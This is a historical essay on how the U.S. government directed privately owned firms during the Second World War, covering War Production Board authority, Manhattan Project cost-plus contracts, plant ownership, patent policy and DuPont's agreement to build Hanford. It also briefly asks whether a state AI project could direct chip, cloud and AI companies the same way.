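# How the Manhattan Project and War Production Board Directed Privately Owned Contractors, and Whether a State AI Project Could Do the Same

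## The firms, the agencies and the difference between owning and directing

A government directs a firm without owning it when it decides what the firm makes, for whom and in what order, while the firm keeps its shareholders and managers. The United States ran much of its economy this way during the Second World War. The War Production Board (WPB), a civilian agency, controlled industrial production from January 1942 to November 1945, but most of the manufacturers remained private companies. The Manhattan District, which the Army Corps of Engineers set up in 1942, ran the atomic bomb project and hired companies to design, build and operate nearly all of its factories.

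Employment on the bomb project peaked at 125,310 people in June 1944. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, took the number from the District's personnel history, whose chart counts contractors' employees. Turnover was high. In an average month a fifth of Hanford's construction workforce left, with three resignations for every dismissal. Contractors therefore made about 610,000 hires before the end of 1946, and Wellerstein estimates that roughly half a million people had worked on the bomb by the end of the war.

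According to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, the project had cost $1.89 billion by the end of 1945, more than four fifths of it for two production sites, Oak Ridge in Tennessee ($1.19 billion) and Hanford in Washington State ($390 million). Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where scientists designed the bombs, received $74 million. Gosling's *The Manhattan Project* (2010), a Department of Energy history, gives a higher figure of about $2.2 billion by the end of the war. Monthly accounts from an earlier official history, which a reader posted under Wellerstein's article, reach that sum only in December 1946, so the lower figure is better for the war years. By either figure, the project accounted for a little under 1 percent of the country's war spending.

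### Two routes to bomb material

An atomic bomb needs a material whose nuclei split when hit by neutrons and release more neutrons, which split other nuclei in a chain reaction. By 1942 scientists had two candidates, uranium-235 and plutonium-239.

Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7 percent of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain the fast chain reaction that a bomb requires. The two are isotopes, forms of one element that differ in weight. They behave identically in chemical reactions, so engineers had to use their weight difference of about 1 percent to enrich the uranium, meaning to raise its share of uranium-235. One Oak Ridge plant, Y-12, sent a stream of charged uranium particles through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter particles more sharply, so the two isotopes land in separate collectors.

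Another Oak Ridge plant, K-25, pumped a uranium gas against thin metal barriers with millions of microscopic holes per square inch. Lighter molecules pass through slightly faster, at a rate inversely proportional to the square root of their weight. The two kinds of molecule in the gas weigh 349 and 352 units, and the square root of 352/349 is about 1.0043, so one pass could raise the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by less than half a percent. K-25 repeated the step through 2,892 stages, according to the Manhattan District's history of the plant, and its product still went to Y-12 for further enrichment.

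Plutonium hardly exists in nature. It forms inside a nuclear reactor (in the 1940s, a "pile") when uranium-238 absorbs a neutron and then decays in two steps. Since plutonium differs chemically from uranium, chemists can dissolve the used fuel and extract the plutonium without having to separate isotopes. But the used fuel was so radioactive that workers had to handle it by remote control, and Gosling describes the step from laboratory extraction to a full-scale plant as a scale-up of about a billion times. No one could be sure in 1942 that either the uranium or the plutonium route would work in time, and the project pursued both. The Hiroshima bomb used uranium and the Nagasaki bomb used plutonium.

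### What each firm did

DuPont, the chemical and explosives company, was responsible for producing plutonium. It designed and built a pilot reactor at Oak Ridge, which University of Chicago scientists operated, and then designed, built and ran Hanford. On December 1, 1942, the Army told DuPont to begin design and construction, one day before the physicist Enrico Fermi and his team in Chicago achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction.

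On the uranium side, the engineering company M. W. Kellogg created a wholly owned subsidiary, Kellex, solely to design K-25. Carbide and Carbon Chemicals, a unit of Union Carbide, ran the plant, which began production in March 1945. Tennessee Eastman, a subsidiary of the photographic company Eastman Kodak, ran Y-12. Allis-Chalmers, a maker of heavy machinery, made the coils for Y-12's magnets. General Electric supplied electrical equipment for the plant and later helped develop a more powerful version of its separating machines.

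Y-12 is a fair example of what directing such firms involved. In January 1943 General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, told the contractors that the first group of 96 separating tanks must be running by July 1 and that they must deliver 500 by the end of the year. The design of the tanks was still changing. Groves set the product and the date but left much of the method to the companies. Tennessee Eastman, for example, chose the layout of the plant's second stage. Groves could impose a schedule on the companies, but the untried equipment did not meet it. Magnet coils shorted out because of rust and sediment in the cooling oil, and in December Groves shut the first group down and sent the coils back to Allis-Chalmers for cleaning. The first four groups did not run together until April 1944, four months late by Gosling's account.

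### Who answered to whom

The civilian side of wartime control began with the Office of Production Management (OPM). *Executive Order 8629* (1941) placed it in the Executive Office of the President, under a director general and an associate director general who served alongside the Secretaries of War and the Navy. William Knudsen, a former head of General Motors, became director general, with the labor leader Sidney Hillman as his associate. Gropman (1996), in *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*, a National Defense University study, judges the OPM ineffective from the start. It had no control over civilian production, and many of the industrialists on its staff wanted to keep serving the consumer market. In August 1941 President Roosevelt placed a new priorities board above the OPM and made Donald Nelson, one of Knudsen's subordinates, the board's executive director, which gave Nelson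 authority over Knudsen on the most important questions.

The WPB replaced both bodies in January 1942. Its chairman was Nelson, previously the chief merchandising executive of Sears. *Executive Order 9040* (Roosevelt, 1942) abolished the OPM, moved its powers to the chairman and declared that his decisions "shall be final". The other members of the Board could only advise Nelson, who answered to the President. Nelson's staff grew to about 20,000.

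His authority was narrower in practice, because the Army and Navy continued to buy their own weapons, as they always had. The two military bodies that mattered most were the Army and Navy Munitions Board and the Army Service Forces. The Board, which dated from 1922, spoke for both services on industrial planning and decided how urgent military orders were. By the time the United States entered the war, it reported to the President. Its forecasts could be wildly wrong. It estimated that an army of four million would need 25,000 tons of copper in the first two years of war, when the true requirement was nearly a million tons. The Army Service Forces, created in 1942 under General Brehon Somervell, supervised purchasing by the Army's supply branches, including the Corps of Engineers. Somervell answered to the Army's Chief of Staff and, on purchasing, to the Under Secretary of War.

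In March and April 1942 Nelson gave the services much of his power over priorities and let them place contracts without the WPB's clearance. A Senate committee under Harry Truman later blamed this for many of Nelson's troubles. Gropman is less sure that Nelson had a realistic alternative, since the services would have fought any attempt to take over their buying, and Roosevelt did not reliably back him. Disputes between agencies kept reaching the President, and in May 1943 the Office of War Mobilization was created under James Byrnes to deal with them. *Coordinating the War Agencies*, a chapter of the Bureau of the Budget's official history, attributes this partly to the demands of strategy and diplomacy on Roosevelt's time. From then on Nelson answered to Byrnes as well as to the President.

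The bomb project began under a separate line of authority. Roosevelt established the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) in June 1941, and it placed research contracts with universities. Its director, the engineer Vannevar Bush, reported directly to the President. When the work outgrew laboratories in 1942, Bush arranged for the Corps of Engineers to take over engineering, procurement and the choice of sites. The Corps set up the Manhattan District in August, first under Colonel James Marshall, and in September the Army put Groves in charge of the entire project.

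The District formally belonged to a branch of the Army Service Forces. In practice, Groves took his policy from a small Military Policy Committee, with members from the Army, the Navy and the OSRD, and from a group above it that included Bush, the Secretary of War and the Army's Chief of Staff and had direct access to the President. He did not answer to Nelson, but he depended on the WPB's system for scarce materials. Within two days of his appointment he had obtained a better priority rating, a code on a purchase order that obliges a supplier to fill it ahead of lower-rated orders. Army officers called area engineers supervised the companies day to day. One in New York administered the design contracts for K-25.

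### Four things that ownership bundles

The owner of a factory ordinarily holds title to the plant, keeps the profits, and decides what to make and whom to sell it to. A government can take one of these rights and leave the owner the rest.

The War Department paid for and owned the K-25 plant, which had cost $512 million by the end of 1945, and Carbide ran it under contract for a fee. The government did not expropriate Carbide, which kept its own factories. Government ownership suited K-25 because the plant had only one possible customer and no peacetime market, so a private company had little reason to buy it. Government ownership also made it easy to change the supervisor without changing the operator. When the Army handed the project to the new civilian Atomic Energy Commission at the end of 1946, Carbide went on running K-25.

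DuPont agreed to build and run the plutonium plants for its costs plus one dollar. Still stung by accusations that it had profiteered in the First World War, it also offered the government the patents. But DuPont gave up its profit in negotiation, not because a law required it, and other contractors earned ordinary fees. Industry as a whole kept the right to profit. Gropman notes that at the height of the war, corporate profits were up more than 100 percent, after taxes and in constant dollars.

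The car companies lost their choice of product. One of Nelson's first acts at the WPB was to stop the manufacture of civilian cars, and the last one left the line on February 10, 1942. General Motors, Ford and Chrysler kept their shareholders and managers, and they made money on military contracts. Directing them took military orders as well as the ban, because the orders gave them something else to make. The industry went on to build more than half of the country's aircraft engines, 80 percent of its tanks and tank parts, and all of the Army's trucks.

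Aluminum producers lost some of their freedom to choose customers in March 1941, more than eight months before Pearl Harbor, when the OPM ordered them to fill defense orders first and set the sequence for serving everyone else. They still owned their smelters, made aluminum and took the profit on it. *Coordinating the War Agencies* describes government orders that went much further and specified to whom a copper producer could deliver and in what quantities. From 1943 the WPB extended this kind of rationing to whole war programs through its Controlled Materials Plan. The right to choose customers was perhaps the easiest of the four to take, since the government needed no contract and no money of its own, only an order that the producer would obey.

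A state AI project, meaning a hypothetical government program that directs private firms to develop the most capable AI, whether or not the government owns them, would depend on three kinds of company. Chip companies such as Nvidia supply the processors that AI models run on, cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft own the data centers and rent out computing power, and AI laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind develop the models. For each kind, the question is which of the four rights a government would have to take to get what it wanted, and whether the company could then continue under its own shareholders and managers.

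## Cost-plus contracts, plant ownership and patents

The Army could keep changing the design of Y-12 during construction because the government had agreed to pay for the changes. Under an ordinary building contract, the firm quotes a price, and every later change means renegotiating it. No firm could sensibly quote a price for the bomb plants. When the Army hired the engineering company Stone & Webster in June 1942 to design and build Y-12, nobody had separated uranium isotopes on an industrial scale. DuPont knew even less about its own task. It agreed on October 3, 1942, to supply engineering for the project, but according to a wartime Hanford memorandum on the website *B Reactor*, it learned the nature of the plutonium work only in November.

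A fixed price would also have been a bad deal for the government. If a builder thinks a job is equally likely to cost $100 million or $150 million, it expects to lose money at any price below the $125 million average, and a cautious builder will ask for more than that. The government then pays at least $125 million even if the job costs only $100 million. The United States could absorb a bad guess far more easily than any one company, so it made sense for the government to carry the risk.

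Under a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract, the government bears the risk of higher costs. It repays the firm's allowable costs and adds a fee that the two sides set in advance and that does not rise with costs.

### One job under three contracts

Suppose both sides estimate that a job will cost $100 million and expect the firm to make $5 million on it. The work stays the same, but the job ends up costing $150 million.

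| Contract | Government pays | Firm's profit or loss | Effect on the firm of each extra dollar of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price of $105 million | $105 million | $45 million loss | Loses $1 |
| Cost plus 5 percent of cost | $157.5 million | $7.5 million profit | Gains 5 cents |
| Cost plus a fixed fee of $5 million | $155 million | $5 million profit | None |

The government would have paid $105 million under any of the three contracts if the estimate had been right. The percentage contract is the only one that rewards a firm for overspending. In the First World War, the Army built its training camps under contracts whose fees rose with cost, and congressional investigators later attacked the waste. The First War Powers Act of December 1941 let the President free war contracts from most of the usual rules, including competitive bidding, but did not let him use percentage-of-cost contracts.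 Executive Order 9001, which put the act into effect, limited a fixed fee to 7 percent of the estimated cost, so a firm could not raise its fee by overrunning the estimate.

A firm could earn a larger fee if the government gave it more work. Stone & Webster's contract began in June 1942 with an estimate of $66 million. The Y-12 National Security Complex's *Y-12, early records from the National Archives at Atlanta* (2012) traces the contract's supplements. In June 1943 the estimate rose to $150 million as the Army added buildings, including a $12 million plant for the second stage of enrichment. By July 1944 it was $346 million, changed in pencil to $390 million, and the contract also covered a pilot plant at Oak Ridge, a laboratory at the University of Chicago and changes to a factory in British Columbia. Under the July supplement, the company was entitled to a fee adjustment, which the two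 sides set at $2.9 million. A fixed fee was therefore fixed only for a given piece of work, and someone had to judge whether costs had risen because of new work or because the firm had done the old work badly.

### From letter contract to final release

Harshaw Chemical of Cleveland made uranium hexafluoride, the gas that K-25 pumped through its barriers. Williams (1994), a Department of Energy official, sent Harshaw's contracts to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission with a key to their code words. They begin with a letter contract, a short preliminary agreement that lets work start and costs be repaid before the full contract is settled.

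The letter, dated January 5, 1944, directed Harshaw to equip a plant in its own building "in the shortest possible time" and to run it as the Army's contracting officer directed. It set no price for the product. It estimated the equipment at $175,000, a figure neither side guaranteed, and it offered advance payments. Harshaw needed written approval for any subcontract or purchase above $10,000. If the two sides had not agreed on a full contract by March 15, the arrangement would end and the government would pay Harshaw's costs up to $100,000.

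They signed the full, or definitive, contract on May 27, ten weeks after that deadline, and dated it back to January 5. By then they knew enough to move from the letter contract to fixed prices. Harshaw would receive $199,872 for the plant and the development work, plus 95 cents for each pound of gas it made from uranium tetrafluoride and $1.35 for each pound it made from uranium dioxide, which takes an extra chemical step. At the large Oak Ridge plants, by contrast, the design kept changing, and the government continued to repay contractors' costs.

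Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who succeeded Marshall as District Engineer in 1943, could sign a contract of any size, but anything above $5 million also needed Groves's approval. Below that level, one of Nichols's officers signed and Nichols approved. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *General Kenneth Nichols's Interview*, recorded in 1965, he recalled that the Army did not formalize these limits until April 1944, when the District had been signing contracts for almost two years. DuPont, still wary after the First World War accusations, had asked for copies of the Army's legal authority, and Nichols's office could not satisfy the company. Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson then delegated the Secretary's full war powers to Groves, retroactive to September 1, 1942.

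Nichols also explained that the District budgeted for work whose final cost nobody knew by keeping enough money to cover its existing commitments plus the cost of closing everything down. It drew more as needed instead of asking for enough to finish the project.

Once work was under way, a firm paid its staff and suppliers and claimed the money back. The War Department's *Administrative Audit Procedures for Cost-Plus-A-Fixed-Fee Supply Contracts* (1946), a manual based on a directive of May 1942, set out how auditors should check the claims. They checked whether the contract allowed each cost, whether the firm had really incurred it and, if it was a direct charge, whether the firm had paid it. A firm could still claim doubtful costs, but had to list them separately and disclose the facts. Auditors concentrated on the firm's own accounting controls and checked more thoroughly where those were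 weak. They were also encouraged to repay firms promptly, since a company waiting for its money could not use it for more production. They had to keep total payments under the maximum stated in the contract and warn the contracting officer if the firm was about to exceed it.

The government could end a war contract for its own convenience, but it then had to settle what it owed, which could take years. Harshaw and the government had reached the 85th modification of their contract by June 1958 and signed a final release in December 1959. Time's *How to Make a Buck* reported that DuPont waited years for its one-dollar fee for Hanford because the contract took so long to terminate. Some firms asked for protection against an early end. Metal Hydrides, which made uranium metal, would not cover the cost of restoring its factory to its original condition if the work stopped suddenly, so the government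 promised to pay for it.

### Fees and the recapture of profits

The largest bomb contractors earned fees far below the 7 percent ceiling. Stone & Webster's $2.9 million fee was about 0.8 percent of its $346 million estimate. Kellex received about $2.5 million for its work on K-25, roughly half a percent of the plant's $512 million cost.

Tennessee Eastman's monthly fee for operating Y-12 was $22,500, plus $7,500 for each of the first seven groups of separating tanks and $4,000 for each additional group. With all 17 groups running, the total would have been $115,000 a month, or about $1.4 million a year. Union Carbide's fee for operating K-25 was $75,000 a month, or $900,000 a year. Each company's yearly fee was between 0.1 and 0.3 percent of what the government had spent on its plant, but a larger share of the running costs alone. A private owner of K-25 would have needed about $26 million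 a year to earn a 5 percent return. Carbide could accept much less because it had put no money into the plant and so had none at risk.

Smaller firms could earn more in percentage terms. According to Lieutenant Colonel Kelley, the Army's area engineer, Metal Hydrides received a fee of 4 percent of its estimated cost of $10 a pound, or 40 cents. The company also kept half of any savings until its total fee reached 7 percent, or 70 cents, which required cutting the cost to $9.40.

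Outside the bomb project, the usual danger in war production was that a fixed price would prove too generous. Suppose a firm agreed to make 1,000 engines at $10,000 each and expected them to cost $9,000. If practice and volume brought the cost down to $6,000, its profit would rise from $1 million to $4 million. To limit such profits, Congress passed the Renegotiation Act in April 1942, which let the War and Navy Departments and the Maritime Commission reopen contracts above $100,000 and take back profits they found excessive. Officials came to review a firm's war business a year at a time instead of contract by contract, so a loss on one order could offset a gain on another. They considered how much capital the firm had contributed, how much risk it had taken and how efficiently it had worked.

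Refunds cost companies less than the amounts they returned because the government also taxed war profits heavily. From 1942 the combined income and excess-profits taxes could take up to 80 percent of a company's income. If the engine maker returned $2 million that would have been taxed at that rate, it lost only the $400,000 it would have kept after tax. Renegotiation still let officials sign quickly at an uncertain price and correct it later, much as a letter contract let them start work without a price.

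### Whether firms had a reason to economize

Critics of cost-plus contracts have long objected that a firm on a fixed fee earns the same whether it saves money or wastes it. Stone & Webster's estimate grew to more than five times its original size, but this is weaker evidence for the objection than it appears, because much of the growth came from additional work and the supplements do not separate the cost of the new buildings from the cost of any inefficiency.

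The evidence on pay is clearer. A War Department agency had to approve each cost-plus-fixed-fee contractor's wage and salary schedules, and salaries above $9,000 a year needed the consent of the Under Secretary and Groves. Universities on research contracts often needed approval too. Even so, the Manhattan District's personnel history records that many scientists demanded more than the District considered justified, and that the District paid because the project could not succeed without them. A fixed-price contractor would have faced the same shortage of scientists but would have had more reason to bargain over pay.

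The auditors could not fully replace that incentive. They checked factory floors and looked for idle equipment, but their three questions established only whether a cost was genuine, not whether someone could have done the job more cheaply. Nichols faced this problem with housing at Oak Ridge, where everyone wanted more houses at the government's expense. He eventually asked Groves for a written order forbidding him to build any without Groves's personal approval. Nichols could then tell the contractors that they had to persuade Groves instead of him.

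The District did use prices when it could describe the job, as it could with the houses. It ordered them a thousand at a time and took bids from six to eight builders. One of the better models cost $6,691 and the cheapest $1,897. The split of savings with Metal Hydrides was a compromise for a task that was only partly understood. But the target was based on the company's own calculation of its costs, so a firm that inflated the target would have collected a bonus for ordinary work.

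Defenders of cost-plus contracts reply that the aim was speed. Stone & Webster's contract required it to work "in the shortest reasonable time", and delay was expensive. The United States spent about $83 billion on defense in the fiscal year that ended in June 1945, or roughly $227 million a day. The $280 million increase in Stone & Webster's estimate equaled about 30 hours of that spending, so it would have more than paid for itself if it had ended the war two days sooner. This is a good argument for spending to save time, but it does not excuse waste that saved no time, and money alone could not prevent delays like the one at Y-12 when the magnet coils failed.

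A company could run a plant well on a fixed fee. Nichols recalled that the operators Tennessee Eastman trained for Y-12, mostly young women who averaged less than an eighth-grade education, produced more than the scientists the physicist Ernest Lawrence had brought from Berkeley to start up the equipment. The company's fee depended on how many groups of tanks it operated, not on how much uranium they yielded, so its pride and reputation with the government probably mattered more than the money.

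The postwar record also suggests that urgency was only part of the reason for these contracts. In its report on 1950, the Atomic Energy Commission said it paid contractors agreed unit prices for processing uranium ore, by then a familiar job, and reimbursed their costs for operating plants or developing a reactor. It also kept the ban on percentage fees.

### Who owned the plants

Y-12 and Hanford, like K-25, were government-owned, contractor-operated plants. Ownership could also be divided within a single factory, as in Cleveland, where Harshaw supplied the building and site while the government paid for and owned the equipment, which Harshaw used rent-free.

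The Atomic Energy Commission kept this arrangement after the war. Several times it considered running new projects with government employees, and each time it decided that an experienced company would work faster. In 1947 it judged that replacing the operators might slow or stop production. The government had the legal power to replace a firm because it owned the plants, but its reliance on the skill of the people running them made that power hard to use.

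Outside the bomb project, the main federal landlord was the Defense Plant Corporation, which the government's Reconstruction Finance Corporation set up in August 1940. It financed factories and leased them to manufacturers, often charging a nominal rent while the manufacturers filled military orders and giving them an option to buy later. By the end of the war it owned nearly all of the country's synthetic rubber capacity and most of its magnesium capacity. The tire maker Goodyear operated three government-owned rubber plants during the war, as well as an aircraft factory that built 4,000 Navy fighters. Time's *Armament from Rubber to Atoms* reported that the Atomic Energy Commission later chose the company to run a $1.2 billion uranium plant in Ohio for a fixed fee. The company had no atomic experience, but the Commission thought Goodyear's knowledge of continuous-flow production would carry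 over.

Firms could also build war plants with their own money and recover the cost through the tax system. A company normally deducts the cost of a factory from its taxable income over the factory's useful life. A 1940 law shortened this to five years if the military certified that the plant was necessary for defense. On a $10 million plant that would normally last 20 years, the yearly deduction rose from $500,000 to $2 million. At an 80 percent tax rate, the extra $1.5 million saved the owner $1.2 million a year. The owner had fewer deductions left after the war, but it expected to pay lower taxes by then. When the emergency period ended in September 1945, the owner could deduct any remaining cost over that shorter period instead of the full five years.

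This method cost the government tax revenue and left it without title to the plant. During the war, the government could direct what the factory made through orders and priorities, but the company decided what to do with it afterwards. When the government leased a plant to a company instead, the plant's future remained undecided until the company bought it or the government disposed of it some other way.

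### Control through patents

Owning a plant did not by itself give the government the rights to inventions its contractors made there. A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, so whoever held the patents on reactors and isotope separation would have some control over who could enter the atomic industry after the war.

The government's research contracts had at first left much of this power with the contractor. Under the OSRD's "long-form" clause, a contractor reported every invention and chose whether to apply for a patent. If it applied, it kept title and gave the government a license for military and defense purposes. If it did not, title went to the government and the contractor received a limited license. The "short-form" clause let the government's contracting officer decide whether to apply and who would own any patent. Officials expected to take all the rights in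 most cases, because these contracts covered basic discoveries and relied on information the government supplied. They could still leave rights with a contractor whose own know-how had led to the invention.

In the summer of 1942 Roosevelt directed that patents be used to control the project as much as possible. According to the Manhattan District's history of its patent work, officials then renegotiated long-form contracts into short-form ones and made the new terms retroactive to the start of each contract. A patent division under Captain Robert Lavender, a retired naval officer, administered the policy for both the OSRD and the District.

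Industrial firms were harder to fit into this policy than universities, because they brought valuable knowledge of their own and often had fixed rules about patents. The District therefore separated atomic uses, which it called the "infield", from all other uses, the "outfield". Suppose a company adapted one of its pumps for K-25 and invented a better seal. The government could take title to the seal, but the company would keep at least the sole license for outfield uses, such as oil refining, and could sublicense it. If the job involved considerable research and the government had to teach the company a great deal about the project, the company was guaranteed only a nonexclusive outfield license. Firms that only supplied standard products, or built equipment to the District's finished designs, did not have to hand over patents. Contractors doing basic research had no guaranteed rights.

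A firm building to the District's designs might also infringe someone else's patent without having time to check. The government accepted that liability. A company selling its own standard products had already had the chance to check existing patents, so it had to protect the government against infringement claims.

DuPont insisted on keeping no patent rights from Hanford, although the District was willing to grant it some. It also refused responsibility for reporting inventions or handling the legal work. Its other contracts carried the standard patent clauses. Before its employees signed a patent application from Hanford, DuPont wanted a University of Chicago representative to state formally that the invention belonged to the employees and not to anyone at the university.

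In three contracts, General Electric asked for more patent rights than the standard clauses gave. It wanted to keep title to any invention that neither controlled the project nor was important to it, with a license for the government. The government would own the rest, and General Electric would receive a nonexclusive license to them with the right to sublicense other companies outside the atomic field. The company later accepted the standard clauses in those contracts, but the District still used General Electric's version for some production orders that involved little development. Several area engineers then put the same clause into contracts with other firms because they thought it had become standard. The patent division had to renegotiate those contracts, except finished ones that had produced no inventions.

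By the end of 1946 the division had recorded about 5,600 inventions and approved 2,100 of them for patent applications. It was administering 1,390 prime contracts and 1,034 subcontracts. Before it cleared a contract, it examined the contractor's notebooks and research reports and collected the documents that transferred title.

Secrecy complicated patenting because a patent normally makes an invention public. The Commissioner of Patents could forbid applicants to disclose what their applications contained, so the government could file without revealing the work. Secrecy also delayed the government's attempts to buy rights from people who had worked on atomic energy independently, because no approved patent claims yet defined their inventions. The lawyers compromised on patents when insisting on full control would have slowed the plants.

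## Why DuPont, Union Carbide and General Electric took the work

A signed contract is poor evidence of how freely a company agreed to it, because that also depends on what the company knew, what it could refuse and what it received in return. DuPont, which left the fullest record of the three, agreed in stages and did not know what the work was for when it agreed to the first.

### How DuPont came to agree

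The Army first hired Stone & Webster to engineer the whole project. By October 1942 officials had concluded that the sites were too far apart and the work too complicated for one company, according to the government's 1945 account, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*. Groves thought that only DuPont could design, build and run the plutonium plants. Some Chicago scientists proposed to design and build the plant themselves with 50 to 100 junior engineers and draftsmen, according to passages from Groves's memoir reprinted in Isegoria's blog post *It had taken them many years to get nylon into mass production* (2025). The construction workforce at Hanford, where the plutonium plants were built, later reached 45,000.

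The main source for DuPont's side is the *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford*, which the government, the University of Chicago and DuPont agreed to in September 1943, shortly before the final contract. In August and September 1942, DuPont lent chemical engineers to the university for work that the Army called militarily important but did not describe. On October 3, it signed a letter contract to help design a pilot plant for chemical separation.

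The government did not explain the work to DuPont until November, when it asked whether a full-scale plant was feasible. DuPont's reviewers spent three days in Chicago and found grave difficulties but no obviously fatal obstacle, provided that experiments not yet done turned out well. The government then asked the company to start at once. DuPont suggested first comparing plutonium with the two other ways of making bomb material, so the government set up a committee of five, including three men borrowed from DuPont. The committee spent six days on the comparison and reported in December, and the government asked again. DuPont repeated that it had no experience in nuclear physics, but the government insisted, and the company signed a letter contract on December 21.

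The Aerospace Corporation's *Authority Review* (1985), a study of old uranium sites done for the Department of Energy, quotes the letter and dates it December 1. The Army probably drafted it on that date and DuPont signed three weeks later, after the two sides revised the terms.

The memorandum is not a neutral record, because DuPont wanted proof that it had not sought the work, and stressing the dangers helped justify the protection it was asking for. But the government signed the same account, and Groves remembered the company's doubts similarly. DuPont's managers told him that they would not design a large plant even in their own specialties without long laboratory research and a trial at intermediate scale. Nylon had taken them years, and it was simple compared with plutonium. *Corporate Partners* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2014) quotes their appraisal that fall that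 plutonium could be ready by 1945 at best and that the chances of this were low.

Groves answered that Germany and its allies might soon be able to make a bomb, that the only defense was the threat to use one in return, and that success would shorten the war and save tens of thousands of American lives. DuPont could not check the first claim, and Germany turned out to be far behind. DuPont also could not judge whether plutonium would work in a weapon, and it formally declined to give an opinion. It had to rely on the government, which wanted it to take the work, for the facts that mattered most to its decision.

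DuPont's president, Walter Carpenter, said in a 1965 interview that the company had "really no alternative" (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *Walter S. Carpenter's Interview*). He cited its long history of helping the country in emergencies and the fear of a German bomb, and did not mention any legal threat. The government had the power to seize the plants of uncooperative firms, but taking DuPont's factories would not have made its engineers design a reactor. *Corporate Partners* credits a call from Roosevelt with finally persuading Carpenter, but Carpenter remembered dealing almost entirely with Groves and Nichols.

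Very few people made DuPont's decision. According to Groves, Carpenter warned the directors that the project could nearly destroy the company and invited them to read the secret papers lying face down in front of them, but none did. Carpenter could not remember the face-down papers and thought Groves's account a little dramatic, but he agreed that the board of about 30 had approved without further discussion. Only the nine or so members of the executive committee knew the details, and the shareholders knew nothing.

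Subcontractors knew less about what they were agreeing to. DuPont and the University of Chicago hired metalworking companies to roll and machine uranium for reactor fuel. The Aerospace Corporation found that, for security, the two contractors placed these orders before anyone could disclose the hazards, and that in some cases nobody ever discussed them with the firm. At least one order listed the uranium only as "special metal". Chicago's medical staff visited plants and tested the air, and DuPont arranged medical examinations for workers. But a machine shop owner who accepted what looked like an ordinary job had not had DuPont's chance to study the dangers and bargain over who would bear them.

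### One dollar and protection against every loss

DuPont made 40 percent of the gunpowder the Allies used in the First World War, about 1.5 billion pounds, according to the museum's *Manhattan Project Spotlight*. Critics later accused the company of encouraging the war for profit. Carpenter thought the charge absurd but expected to hear it again, and he said working without profit was "not entirely unselfish". If the plutonium plant had failed after the government paid DuPont a large fee, the company would have had to defend both the failure and the fee.

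Groves recalled that DuPont wanted no fee and that the dollar was included purely for legal reasons. According to further extracts from his memoir in Isegoria's *Ever-present in our thinking was the sad example of the luminous watch-dial* (2025), the government paid the dollar soon after Japan's surrender. Its auditors then objected that the contract had not run its full term and asked DuPont to return 33 cents. That objection may be why Time reported in 1950 that the company had only just been paid.

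DuPont gave up less than it seems by forgoing a normal fee for Hanford. At Stone & Webster's rate, the fee would have been roughly $3.3 million, and wartime taxes could have cut that to about $650,000. This was a small sum for a company of DuPont's size, and giving it up gave the company an answer to anyone who called it a profiteer.

The protection against losses was worth far more. Each Hanford reactor was to be a block of graphite with uranium in aluminum tubes running through it. River water would flow past the uranium through a gap less than a tenth of an inch wide. Water absorbs some of the neutrons that keep the reaction going, so losing the water would speed the reaction up. According to the 1943 memorandum, if the flow stopped and the safety devices failed, the water would begin to boil within three seconds. The reactor could then burst or burn and spread radioactive smoke over an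 area that everyone would have to leave. Engineers expected the reaction to slow as the uranium heated up, but they had not proved it. Carpenter remembered that about 50,000 people were at the site or nearby, and that there was a plan to evacuate them all at short notice.

The government promised in the letter contract to cover loss, injury and damage "of any kind and for any cause whatsoever" connected with the work. The government also accepted that DuPont had no special knowledge of the field and would depend on the government's data. The First War Powers Act allowed the Army to make this promise without regard to other laws on contracts. At DuPont's request, Bush explained the arrangement in a letter to Roosevelt, who initialed it, and the company kept a photographic copy.

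Private insurance was not a realistic substitute, because only the government could have offered DuPont unlimited cover without telling outsiders what it was covering. Groves could have told a single insurer about the risks, but insurers spread large risks among many firms, and each would have needed to know too much. Insurers also could not have set a price, because nobody knew how likely an accident was, how much damage it might do or when injuries would appear. Groves had in mind the workers who had painted watch dials with luminous radium paint during the First World War and fell ill years later. The government therefore set up a fund, under DuPont's control, to pay smaller claims for many years, with each payment subject to the government's approval.

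DuPont also negotiated terms that made the work tolerable for its staff. It could keep paying them on its own scales, which were 1.5 to 2.5 times what the government or universities paid for similar work. It recovered a share of its general overhead as well as its direct costs, and it could leave nine months after the war ended. It refused to operate the pilot reactor at Oak Ridge, partly because of the liability, so the University of Chicago ran it and DuPont sent employees there to train.

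### Who decided what at Hanford

Once DuPont had signed, the government set the goal and the scale of the plant. The company had planned four reactors, and it drew up a schedule showing when one, two, three or four of them could produce enough plutonium for each successive bomb. The Army then thought each bomb would need 15 to 18 kilograms. It chose to build three reactors. Scientists in Chicago supplied the physics and had to agree to every major technical decision before DuPont acted on it.

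That still left much to the company's judgment. DuPont's engineers had been developing a reactor cooled by helium gas, while scientists in Chicago had designed one cooled by water. Crawford Greenewalt, a chemical engineer and the company's liaison with the scientists, worried about corrosion and boiling in the water design, but he worried more that no one could build the helium compressors in time. In February 1943, according to Gosling, he reluctantly accepted the water-cooled design.

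DuPont could also resist requests. Some Chicago physicists wanted a large program on reactors using heavy water, a rarer form of water that absorbs fewer neutrons, in case the graphite reactors failed. DuPont objected that this would draw away people it needed, and Groves approved only a small experimental reactor. Greenewalt also objected to making polonium, which Los Alamos needed for the device that starts a bomb's chain reaction. But the Army put its request in writing, and by May 1945 four tubes in one reactor were producing polonium. DuPont left the refining to Los Alamos.

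### The extra tubes

A reactor keeps running only if the neutrons from each round of fission cause at least as many fissions in the next. The surplus is called excess reactivity. If 1,000 fissions lead to 1,020, the surplus is 2 percent, which was about the most a reactor of this type could have. Everything else inside the reactor, including the cooling water, the aluminum and the control rods, used up some of that surplus. Adding uranium around the edge increases it because fewer neutrons escape.

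The 1943 design had about 1,500 tubes for uranium in each reactor. The memorandum noted that by-products of fission might absorb neutrons and "poison" the reactor, and that nobody knew whether this would outweigh the effect of plutonium buildup, which would speed the reaction. Its signatories proposed keeping some excess reactivity in reserve. DuPont later built each reactor with 2,004 tubes, about a third more.

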